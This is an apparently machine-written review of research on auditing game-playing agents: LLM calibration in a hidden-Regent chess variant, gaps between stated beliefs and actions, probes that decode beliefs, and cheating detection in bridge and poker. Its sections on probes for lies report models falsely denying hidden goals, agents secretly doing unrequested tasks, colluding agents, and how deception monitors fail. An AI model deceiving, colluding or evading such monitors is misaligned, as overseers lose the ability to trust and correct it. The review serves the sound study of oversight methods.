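Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asks agents for their belief and their move together. In his game, Regent Chess, a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer this status to any other piece without using up the turn, and can do so again after 15 more moves.

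On each turn, the model sees the board, its own earlier moves and which of its own pieces is the Regent. It replies with a move and a probability for each square where it thinks the opposing Regent might be, leaving some probability for pieces it doesn't name. The software records every transfer, so Joshi can check the answer afterwards.

Most of the results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which played 80 scored games. It captured 62 pieces that it had given a more than 50% chance of being the Regent, but only one of them was the Regent. The first batch of games had 22 of these captures, and the second had 40, including the correct one.

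Joshi compares the model's Brier score with that of an observer who gives every opposing piece the same probability of being the Regent. With ten opposing pieces, each gets 10%. If the captured piece is not the Regent, the observer's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, while a model that gave the piece 80% has an error of 0.8² = 0.64. Over all scored captures, the model averaged 0.1445, about seven times the 0.0203 average for equal probabilities. Captures made with high confidence accounted for about 99% of the difference.

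### Why captures are a special case

Captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs. The game ends when a player captures the Regent, so the model can make at most one correct capture per game, however many other pieces it takes.

The pieces the model can capture are also unrepresentative. Suppose a piece has a 60% chance of being the Regent, and the opponent leaves its Regent exposed one time in ten but other pieces half the time. If the piece is exposed, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 23%. The model could see that the piece was exposed, so it should have allowed for this. But the observer with equal probabilities doesn't allow for it either, and loses less because its probabilities were low to begin with. The sevenfold difference therefore probably overstates how poor the model's beliefs were in general.

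Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn with a usable answer, except in the opening, when the Regent must still be the king. The model again did worse than equal probabilities would have, with a Brier score 0.059 higher in the first batch and 0.070 higher in the second, so its overconfidence was not limited to captures.

However, many answers were missing by the middle of the game. The share of usable replies fell from 86% in the model's first 25 moves to 48% in the next 25. It fell less in ordinary chess with the same format, from 86% to 66%, so tracking a hidden Regent seems to make the task harder.

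### Other models and a fixed opponent

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer replies allowed | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 22–79% |

The last four intervals overlap too much for the table to show whether stronger models are better calibrated. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash to write longer replies changed its rate by 11 percentage points, compared with a 15-point gap between it and GPT-5 mini. None of these models is among the strongest now available.

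Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may also be an unusually bad case. Joshi notes that it was the worst calibrated of 15 models on a separate benchmark. He replies that general overconfidence would have spread the errors evenly, whereas nearly all of the excess error came from high-confidence captures. This reply is weak because the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes will dominate the excess error of almost any overconfident model.

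All the games were against the same program, which follows fixed rules and doesn't react to what the model believes. Since its rules are known, Joshi could check whether the task was possible. Once transfers were allowed, no method he tried, including a tracker he built by hand, reliably beat assigning equal probabilities, because the program times its transfers almost at random. The model's mistake was therefore being too confident about where the Regent was. An opponent that transferred the status in response to threats might be easier to predict, but nobody has tested the models against one.

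### Whether the answers can be trusted

Answers like these may be strategic, depend on how the question is worded, or have little to do with how the agent chose its action. The two designs address these problems to different degrees.

These studies deal best with the problem of strategic answers. Other players never see an agent's answers, so it can't gain anything in the game by lying. But a model told to play a mafioso might stay in character even in private, so Karpov and colleagues leave Mafia members out of their figures on accuracy, confidence and votes.

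Neither design removes the effect of a question's wording on the beliefs agents report. In one Mafia game, Bailey moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects while still labelling Gray a villager with 75% confidence, and later voted for Gray. The vote was consistent with the ranking but not with the role label, so an auditor who had asked for only one of them could have reached either verdict.

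Earlier answers can also influence later ones. MafiaScope can include an agent's earlier answers in new questions, and Karpov and colleagues warn that this may anchor the reply. Yang and colleagues face the same problem in their Werewolf test, because they show each model its previous belief before asking how an accusation changed it. They did this to isolate the effect of the accusation, and they leave a comparison with independent answers to future work.

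The hardest question is whether the answer describes the belief behind the action. MafiaScope gets the answer and the vote from separate runs of the model, which may reason differently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences between the five rounds of reasoning. A mismatch between an answer and a vote could therefore mean that the two runs reached different conclusions, rather than that the agent ignored its belief.

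Joshi avoids this by taking both from one reply, but asking for a belief might change the move. The model also doesn't necessarily use its stated belief to choose the move. Of 91 captures on turns when the model named at least two candidates, only 24 took a named piece, about what chance would produce. In one game, the model gave two squares a 70% and 20% chance of holding the Regent, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won even though neither square it had named was correct.

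Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's reported confidence reflects how committed it is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. That could explain why an agent's confidence predicts its vote better than it predicts the truth, but neither game study tests this.

### Stated confidence and action elsewhere

Other experiments have found large gaps between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on the same events at market prices. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so those models could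 do the task. A model might revise its belief after seeing the market price, but moving partway toward the price wouldn't change which side was the better bet.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models decline to answer hard questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining earned nothing. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least

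λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points, the rule is to answer only when confidence is above 91%. The models almost never declined to answer, even with penalties as high as 100. On one difficult set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its decisions followed the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Applying the rule for them, using their stated confidence, improved their scores, so that confidence contained useful information the models weren't acting on.

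The same can happen in simpler tasks. Okcu and colleagues give three examples from their maze in which the model correctly said a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between models' stated beliefs and their actions.

Smolin and Wilder provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was Werewolf. In that part, a model read what one innocent player had seen and answered 16 questions about whether another player was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. The researchers then tested whether a single hidden number, the belief, could explain all the answers:

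log-odds of choosing an action = a + b × log-odds of the belief

Here a and b are constants for each question, and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The approach builds on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to test whether stated probabilities and decisions are consistent with each other.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. The predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

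These results are compatible with the failures above, because ranking cases correctly is easier than acting at the right threshold. Suppose an agent is instructed to vote someone out if the chance that they are a werewolf exceeds 33%, but it does so only above 70%. Its votes still follow its beliefs perfectly, so Smolin and Wilder's method could predict them, but every case between 33% and 70% would count as an error under the rule.

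Smolin and Wilder described the same choice to models as a probability threshold, as a bet, and as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the description, and they often needed a stronger belief before they would bet. The strongest model came closest to the intended threshold in all three versions. So if an agent votes against a player it rates as only 40% likely to be mafia, that vote alone doesn't show that the agent ignored its belief. An auditor first needs to work out from the agent's other decisions how sure it usually has to be before it votes.

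## Reading beliefs from a language model's internal activity

An agent's stated beliefs can depend on how the auditor words the question, and they may differ from the beliefs that led to its move. If the model is openly available, an auditor can examine its internal activity instead. A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The lists at the end of the prompt matter most here because the model uses them to choose its next word. When the prompt ends by asking for a move, these lists show the model's activity just before it acts.

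A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact from one of these lists:

scores for the possible answers = weights × activity + constants

A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers fit the weights to recordings of the model's activity from many games where they know the hidden fact, then test the probe on games they left out of its training. The model doesn't change, and it never receives the probe's output.

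Three-card poker shows why the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model holds the queen and its opponent bets. The model's activity will reflect the bet, since the bet is in the prompt. A probe trained on many such hands will learn that the bettor usually has the king, and will give the king a probability of about 3/4 even if the model never computed what the opponent might hold. In that case the inference comes from the probe, which has learned a player model from its training games.

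### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu compared probes with direct questions. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all well behind today's best models, in three kinds of game:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt lists the payoffs for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 rounds.
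- In an enlarged form of Kuhn poker, three players each get one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, while the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

The researchers collected 4,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 games of The Chameleon. They used 65% of each set to train the probes, 15% to choose settings and the rest for testing. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same information and asked, for instance, which card an opponent was most likely to hold.

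| What the model had to infer | Test games | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's probability of choosing A | 800 | Probe |
| Equilibrium of the matrix game | 800 | Probe |
| Opponent's card in poker | 400 | Probe |
| Who the chameleon is | 230 | Probe |
| The secret word | 230 | Asking |

The models could calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs, so it isn't a hidden fact. When asked for it, they did worse than a rule that always gave the average equilibrium from the training games.

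The secret word is an exception partly because the researchers could not use an ordinary probe. The 16 candidate words change from game to game, so a probe has no fixed set of answers to learn. The researchers instead measured how closely the model's activity matched its internal code for each word. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether asking the model works better than using a trained probe.

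The other comparisons favour the probes in a different way, because each probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of games with the right answers, while the model gets a question and no examples. In poker, the probe can learn how these particular language models bet with each card, but the model has had no chance to learn this. A more accurate probe therefore doesn't prove that the model's internal activity contains information that its answers leave out. A fairer test would show the model some completed hands, with the cards revealed, before questioning it.

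The probes' advantage does not seem to depend on how the games are worded. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they presented the matrix game as a business decision and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy.

### Checking where the inference happens

The researchers also trained a linear predictor on the raw game record, including the payoffs and all past actions, instead of the language model's activity. If this predictor did as well as the probe, the probe's success would not be evidence that the model had inferred anything.

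They ran this control for Llama 3.1 in the matrix games. The predictor was almost as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which mostly requires counting. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or identifying the opponent's "type", while the probe scored well above chance at both.

The task with types shows why the raw record isn't enough. The prompt describes two possible opponents. In one example, the first type chooses A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. If the opponent plays A, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

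odds of the second type = (0.63 ÷ 0.28)² × (0.37 ÷ 0.72) ≈ 2.6

which is a probability of 72%. The percentages change from game to game, so an A can favour the second type in one game and the first type in another. A linear predictor gives an A the same weight in every game, so it can't make this adjustment. The language model must have combined the moves with the percentages somewhere in its layers.

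This is good evidence that the model transforms the game record, but the model may not compute the opponent's type as such. A large network computes a huge number of combinations of its inputs, and a probe could assemble the right answer from combinations the model uses for something else.

A further test measured how easily probes could find the opponent's type. The researchers trained a series of probes, each on all the data so far, and counted how many bits they would need to record the opponent's type given each probe's predictions for the next batch. Guessing takes one bit per answer. Probes on Llama's best layer reduced this to about 0.54 bits, on Qwen's to 0.55 and on gpt-oss's to 0.83. Probes on the early layers did no better than guessing, even though those layers had access to the whole prompt. The opponent's type therefore becomes readable only after many layers of processing,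 as we would expect if the model, rather than the probe, does most of the computation.

The control with the raw record covers only the matrix games. In the enlarged poker game, higher bets probably correlate with higher cards in a fairly simple way, so the probe could be doing much of the inference itself.

An earlier paper, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), applied a stricter test to small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It trained them on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states, for which the researchers could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. They could therefore look for the probabilities themselves in the network's activity instead of the hidden fact. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear projection of the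 network's activity closely reproduced that fractal.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) looked for something similar in a transformer trained on poker. Probes could identify hand categories, such as a pair or two pair, and plots of the activity showed triangular shapes like those in the earlier work. The resemblance is suggestive, but weaker evidence than a match with calculated probabilities.

### How decoded beliefs degrade

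Sobotka and colleagues made the task with types harder in two ways. In one version, each type's chance of playing A depended on whether the round was red or blue. In the other, the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, so the model first had to work out how each would play. Linear-probe accuracy fell below 65% in the colour version, and in the payoff version it was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell in the same way with a more flexible, nonlinear probe, so the decline was not simply due to the information taking a form that linear probes miss.

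Some of the decline may come from weaker evidence. In the paper's example of a prompt with only payoffs, one type plays A 51% of the time at equilibrium and the other plays it 70% of the time, so even a perfect reasoner would need many rounds to tell them apart. Weaker evidence is a less likely explanation in the version with colours, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, did better there than in the original task.

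Sobotka and colleagues also tested how well Llama's activity preserved each of the opponent's past moves. By round 15, probes needed about 20 passes through the training data to learn to read the first and latest moves, and more for moves in the middle. They interpret this as a bias towards the beginning and end of the game. This bias would be a mistake against an opponent with a fixed strategy, because the order of that opponent's moves carries no information. But a move that is easier to read doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's belief. A direct test would be to change one move in the middle and measure how much the decoded belief shifts.

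Beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule as games went on. After each move, the log-odds between the two types should change by

ln(probability of the move for one type ÷ probability of the move for the other)

If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing an A should raise the log-odds of the second type by 0.81, and seeing a B should lower them by 0.67. Early in the matrix games, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount. They also followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated beliefs did. But the correlation between their changes and the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, the correlation fell this far by the third turn. In later rounds of the matrix games, the decoded beliefs usually changed too little in response to new evidence.

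One possible reason is that the model tracks the proportion of As instead of the number. Another A can raise the proportion by as much as a third after two rounds, but always by less than a twentieth after 20. Bayes' rule requires the same change in log-odds in both cases.

### From belief to action

The paper claims that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of matrix games. This suggests that the models had useful information and failed to act on it, although the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

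First, it counts gains of any size, so if a model gives the better action a probability of 97%, always choosing it still counts as an improvement.

In many of these games, choosing well also required no belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 points, while action A yields 4.2 or 4.4. If the models' choices could be improved in 95% of all games, games of this kind must make up at least 45 of those 95 percentage points. So the models often chose badly for reasons unrelated to using a belief. The prompt also included a warning that players might adapt, which could give a model a reason to consider later rounds.

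Llama chose badly partly because it was biased toward the letter A. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The bias remained when the researchers listed B first.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and considerably changed the models' choices across the three games, but it did not consistently improve their payoffs. Gao and colleagues similarly found that telling Werewolf agents to follow an estimate didn't make them play better.

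These payoff comparisons don't show whether the activity a probe reads affects the model's choices. To test this, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's activity while it runs. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity, for example to push the model towards believing that an opponent held a high card. They then compared the steered model's choices with those it made when the opponent actually held a high card.

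In the matrix games, steering moved the models' choices closer to the target in around 70% of 300 trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was only about 50% in 200 trials. So the internal activity has some influence on the move, at least in the matrix games.

The effect may be weak because the model holds the belief but makes poor use of it, or because its choice depends on other activity that overlaps only partly with what the probe reads. Sobotka and colleagues argue that both count as a belief–action gap, because the model had accurate information in an easily usable form and didn't take full advantage of it.

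That is a reasonable position for someone trying to improve the agent, but an auditor needs to separate the two explanations. Suppose a probe shows an 80% chance that the opponent holds the king, and the agent calls with a queen anyway. If the agent used that estimate, the call looks like a bad decision or a deliberate loss. If it didn't, the agent may have failed to notice the danger. The auditor can't determine which happened from the probe alone. The same distinction arises in research on deception, where *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that detecting deceptive behaviour in a model's activity and controlling it do not always succeed together.

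A model can play well even when its belief is hard to decode. In another experiment with the type task, all three versions included the payoffs. Probes had the most trouble identifying the opponent's type in the version without stated percentages, yet Llama chose the best action in 94% of those games. It may have gone directly from the past moves and payoffs to a choice, as the Generals.io agent seems to do.

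Newer models may be better at acting on what they believe, at least in simple games. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three if it had always chosen the best response to its stated beliefs. These figures are based on stated beliefs, so they aren't comparable with the 95% for decoded beliefs. Decoding beliefs requires access to a model's internal activity, which the companies that run closed models don't give to outsiders, so outside auditors can't probe most of the strongest models.

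### Probes for lies

In a game such as Werewolf, an auditor may care more about whether an agent is lying than about its exact beliefs. According to *Lies We Can See*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used linear probes to detect deception in Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew.

Calling a statement a lie requires a view of what the speaker believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. An honest mistake doesn't count. But if a villager thinks Bob is innocent and calls him a werewolf anyway, the statement is a knowing falsehood even if Bob turns out to be one. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

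- The text it has read clearly supports the belief, as when the prompt tells an agent its role.
- The model states the belief once researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, including deception games, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. In nearly all of the transcripts, a reader could tell from the text or common knowledge whether the model was lying. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that a reader could not detect. Two specially trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. Once the models' reasoning was removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The best probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The probes also transferred well to agents secretly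 working on tasks their users had not requested.

These probes don't test for statements that are true but misleading, which may be the more common problem in social games. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) found that language-model agents playing 1,100 games of Among Us deceived mostly by being evasive or ambiguous, not by lying outright. Training a separate probe for each kind of deception has had mixed results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given type ranked among the best three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

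Probes may also do well on one test but poorly on another. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Kumar (2026) notes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes can score above 0.96 on clean tests and still be very fragile when the type of text changes.

Even a perfect transfer score can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about history scored 1.0 on lies about geography and science. But all the lies followed the same prompt template, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template. A probe trained only on Werewolf could also learn to recognise how players in the werewolf role talk.

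A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting agents that falsified information. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%.

The agents under investigation in that test ran on Gemini, a closed model, so the researchers fed the agents' transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its internal activity instead. An auditor can use this method on any agent whose transcript is available, but it shows how GLM processes the transcript, not what Gemini believed when it acted.

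## Bridge and poker: detecting players who know what they should not

Some players cheat by getting information that the rules hide from them, such as a partner's cards. An auditor who knows all the cards can look for this in the record of play, without access to the player's internal state. The auditor checks whether the player's decisions fit what they were allowed to know, or fit the hidden cards suspiciously well.

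*Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (2020) analyses three-card poker in which a player may look at the face-down third card, which gives away the opponent's card. Suppose the second player holds Q and faces a bet. An honest player who follows the equilibrium calls a third of the time, whatever the bettor holds. A player who has peeked always calls against J and always folds against K. A call against J is therefore three times as likely from the cheat, and a fold against K is one and a half times as likely. For a whole record, the auditor multiplies these factors:

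likelihood ratio = product, over all decisions, of (probability of the action with the hidden information ÷ probability of the action without it)

One call against J and three folds against K give a ratio of 3 × 1.5³, or about 10. Boonstra and Meester (2024) explain in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* that Bayes' rule multiplies such a ratio by the odds of cheating before the evidence, and that leaving those odds out is the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show that the player is ten times as likely to be a cheat as to be honest.

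The test needs a model of honest play, which could come from human games, as in Skat. It detects only the use of hidden information, so the ratio stays at 1 if a cheat plays exactly as an honest player would. The patent text in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,604,541* treats this as harmless, because knowing hidden cards helps only a player who acts on that knowledge.

### Why 2,200 to 1 may not be enough

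Suppose an auditor finds 40 close decisions in a player's record. An honest player makes the choice that works best against the actual cards half the time, and one who can see the hidden cards does so 80% of the time. This player got 32 right:

likelihood ratio = (0.8 ÷ 0.5)^32 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)^8 ≈ 2,200

If one player in 1,000 cheats, the odds that a given player is cheating are 1 to 999 before the evidence and about 2.2 to 1 after it, which is a probability of 69%. Replacing one wrong decision with a right one multiplies the odds by four, so the probability would be 36% with 31 right decisions and 90% with 33.

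Now suppose the auditor screens 10,000 players, ten of whom cheat. The table shows how many players a program would flag on average.

| Correct choices needed for a flag | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 32 or more | 6 | 1 |
| 30 or more | 8 | 11 |
| 28 or more | 10 | 83 |

The lowest threshold is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but nearly nine in ten of the players it flags are honest. The highest threshold flags only one honest player in 11,000. An accuser could truthfully cite that figure, but among 10,000 players we should still expect about one honest player to be flagged.

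These calculations also treat the 40 decisions as independent. Suppose instead that they consist of 20 pairs, and the second choice in each pair always repeats the first because both reflect the same habit. The auditor then has only 20 independent pieces of evidence, 16 of them pointing to cheating. The ratio falls to about 47, and the probability of cheating drops from 69% to under 5%.

A collusion detector is of little use if it also flags honest players. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), AI agents played blackjack, and one language-model monitor flagged all 20 sessions with collusion and 19 of the 20 without it. A flag from that monitor multiplies the odds of collusion by only 1.05.

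### Suspicious bids in online bridge

In bridge, two partnerships compete, and each player sees only their own 13 cards. The players first bid for a contract, which sets how many tricks a side must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. The side that lost the bidding leads a card, and then one member of the winning side lays their hand face up as the "dummy". Their partner, the declarer, plays both hands. Partners may tell each other about their cards only through bids and plays whose meaning the opponents can also learn, but partners playing online can break this rule by talking on the phone.

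Yan (2010), in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, challenged AI researchers to detect this automatically. The paper has no experiment, but it outlines a procedure:

1. Work out which actions would be reasonable given the player's own cards and the bidding so far.
2. Do the same with the partner's cards added.
3. Flag the action if it is reasonable only with the partner's cards.

Yan illustrates this with a deal from a real online game. South had three spades and five diamonds, and North had six spades. West bid one heart, and North doubled, which asked South to name their best suit. East then bid two hearts. By Yan's analysis, three diamonds was the only reasonable bid given South's cards and the bidding. South bid two spades, which suited North's hand perfectly. North's double was a poor bid with six spades, but an honest South was unlikely to realise that.

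The same idea works for penalty doubles, which players use to raise the stakes when they expect the opponents' contract to fail. If the opponents need ten of the 13 tricks, the other side defeats the contract by winning four. A double looks suspicious if the player could expect only two tricks from their own hand and the bidding, but five if they also knew their partner's cards.

This procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. A cautious South might honestly bid two spades because it commits the side to eight tricks instead of nine. If one in 20 honest players would make that bid, and half of players who knew North's cards would, the bid multiplies the odds of cheating by ten. A prior probability of one in 1,000 would then rise to about 1%. Yan also warns against accusing anyone over one or two such actions, since they could come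 from a lucky guess, a misclick or an imaginative expert.

Yan suggested comparing a program's verdicts with those of expert committees. He also proposed a double-blind experiment in which some pairs are told to cheat, which would be a better test because the committees can be wrong. Bridge programs in 2010 did not play consistently at expert level, so he thought a modest system might at first only reduce the number of cases experts had to review.

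### Whose actions benefit whom

Players can also collude without sharing any cards. In poker, two partners might agree that whenever one raises, the other will raise again with any hand to drive out a third player. Each of these moves is legal on its own. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, look for such agreements by asking who gains from each player's actions:

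effect of player k on player j = sum, over k's actions, of (j's expected winnings after the action − j's expected winnings before it)

A poker strategy that a computer learned through self-play supplies the expected winnings. In an example with three players, the effects of A's and B's actions are:

| | A's actions | B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 |
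| Effect on C | −5 | −7 |

One score adds up how much A and B help or hurt themselves and each other, which gives −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. A second measures how much better they treat each other than they treat C, which gives (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. Both scores are the highest of any pair at the table.

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable human data with identified colluders, so they created 14 artificial players for a shortened form of hold'em. The players in two pairs, one strong and one weak, had learned to value their partner's winnings at 90% of their own. Every group of three players played a million hands.

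The researchers computed each score with two sources of expected winnings, which produced four rankings. Both colluding pairs were in the top four of 91 pairs in every ranking. The weak colluders lost money overall, so an auditor who looked only at big winners would have missed them.

The scores also flagged players who had no agreement to collude. Some of the artificial players always played as if the person on their left or right were their partner, whoever sat there. Two of these came first in both rankings by the second score, ahead of the real colluders. Because the method measures only effects and not intent, Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a way to choose cases for human investigation.

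The method also needs a lot of data. In a smaller test, the colluders still ranked in the top four with 100,000 hands per group, but each pair's score combined its games with 12 different third players, for a total of 1.2 million hands. The researchers point out that professionals often play over 400,000 hands a year online. At 400,000 hands a year, two professionals would have to play at the same tables for three years to produce 1.2 million hands together.

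In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) use mutual information, which measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's. They report that it detects different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extend it to poker. Honest poker players' actions also share some mutual information, because they respond to each other's bets and to the same shared cards, so an auditor has to know how much is normal.

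### Poker accounts that could see every card

In September 2007, players on internet forums accused the poker site Absolute Poker of having an account that could read opponents' private cards. The accusations led the site's regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, to open an investigation by October.

A similar scandal followed at UltimateBet, which later joined Absolute Poker in one network. In 2008, the commission found that cheats had used software that let them see opponents' cards. It held Russ Hamilton, a former world champion who had been a consultant to the site, largely responsible for cheating players out of $6.1 million. A year later it raised its estimate to $22.1 million.

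A poker site's internal records show every card in every hand. A player's copy normally shows only their own cards and any that others revealed. Players can therefore notice that someone's results look implausible, but they can't check most of that person's decisions against the hidden cards without the site's help. This is a serious weakness when the site's own software is leaking the cards.

### Online bridge since 2020

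Elite bridge moved online during the pandemic. University of Cincinnati's *After year of ‘rampant’ cheating, elite bridge tries to clean up* (2021) summarises a New York Times report in which players, officials and data analysts described a surge in cheating and a backlog of disciplinary cases.

One method was "self-kibitzing", in which a player logs in under a second name as a spectator and sees all four hands. The English Bridge Union banned a player for two years for doing this between March and June 2020, according to a notice on the bridge news site Neapolitan Club.

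Two leading players, Michal Nowosadzki and Sylvia Shi, admitted to self-kibitzing in 2020. According to an opinion column on Neapolitan Club, the platform Bridge Base Online played a critical part in catching them. The column says the platform identifies self-kibitzers from login names, computer locations, phone numbers and internet providers, and that in these two cases statistics and the deals themselves strengthened the evidence and led to the admissions.

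Each kind of evidence can supply what the others lack. A login record may show that someone at the player's address was watching all four hands, but that person could be a relative. The deals may show that the player's choices fit the hidden cards, but not how the player saw them. A confession can connect the login to the player's choices, though it is less independent if the player has already seen the other evidence or confesses as part of a settlement. Neapolitan Club's *Sylvia Shi* reports that Shi accepted a negotiated resolution with the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL), which suspended her for three years. Curtis Cheek, another top player, confessed and reached a similar agreement with the United States Bridge Federation.

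Partners who tell each other their cards by phone don't need a second login, so detecting them relies more on how they bid and played. The Polish Bridge Union suspended one pair for 24 months after finding many unusual bids and plays that fitted the partner's undisclosed cards "with 100% accuracy", according to a ruling quoted by Neapolitan Club. A perfect match would be very strong evidence if the investigators listed every unusual action before looking at the partner's cards, but much weaker if they picked out the actions because they matched.

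Investigations like these take a lot of expert time. In *Cheating Detection* (September 2021), the economist and expert bridge player Zeckhauser proposed a program that could screen thousands of players with little of it. The program would compare a pair's bidding and defense, where secretly knowing a partner's cards helps, with each member's play as declarer, where the partner's cards are already on the table. This partly controls for skill, since a strong player should do well at both. The program could miss self-kibitzers, who also see their opponents' cards and so gain as declarer too, but Zeckhauser notes that most high-level online events had already blocked that method.

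He also wanted a second system to check any pair the first one flagged, and a person to judge the case before any penalty. The second check is most useful on different deals, because both systems would otherwise analyse the same lucky guesses.

The ACBL now uses computer-based detection in disciplinary cases. ACBL District 11's *Computer Based Cheating Detection* explains that the league makes final decisions on discipline, and an outside institute makes them in arbitrations. Under a policy from August 2025, the league reduces the penalty for pairs who can prove they did not cheat after 2021.

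That could be hard to prove. In the example with 40 decisions, a score of 20 is about 7,500 times as likely from an honest player as from the cheat. But that score hardly helps to rule out a player who looks at the hidden cards only once or twice in a session.

Zeckhauser thought the program should be secret, so that cheats could not learn how to avoid it. An ACBL project called EDGAR instead planned to let outside statisticians and programmers inspect the algorithm. Secrecy also makes it harder for an accused player to find an error.

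### Luck, selection and skill

Accused bridge players usually say that they were lucky, or that they made an odd play because they didn't know what they were doing, according to the blog post *Self-kibbitzing and other forms of cheating in bridge* (2021). Examining more hands can test a claim of luck, provided the accuser doesn't choose the hands by their results. An honest player with 80 close decisions gets about 40 right. If the accuser presents 32 of those and eight of the wrong ones, the player appears to have got 32 out of 40 right, the same record that gave a ratio of 2,200.

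A single strange hand may be examined only because it looked suspicious. In 2022, an amateur with a weak hand called a professional's all-in raise in a livestreamed poker game, which led to accusations of cheating. The casino investigated and found no evidence of wrongdoing. To avoid this kind of selection, the auditor should decide in advance which decisions count and what would count as a match.

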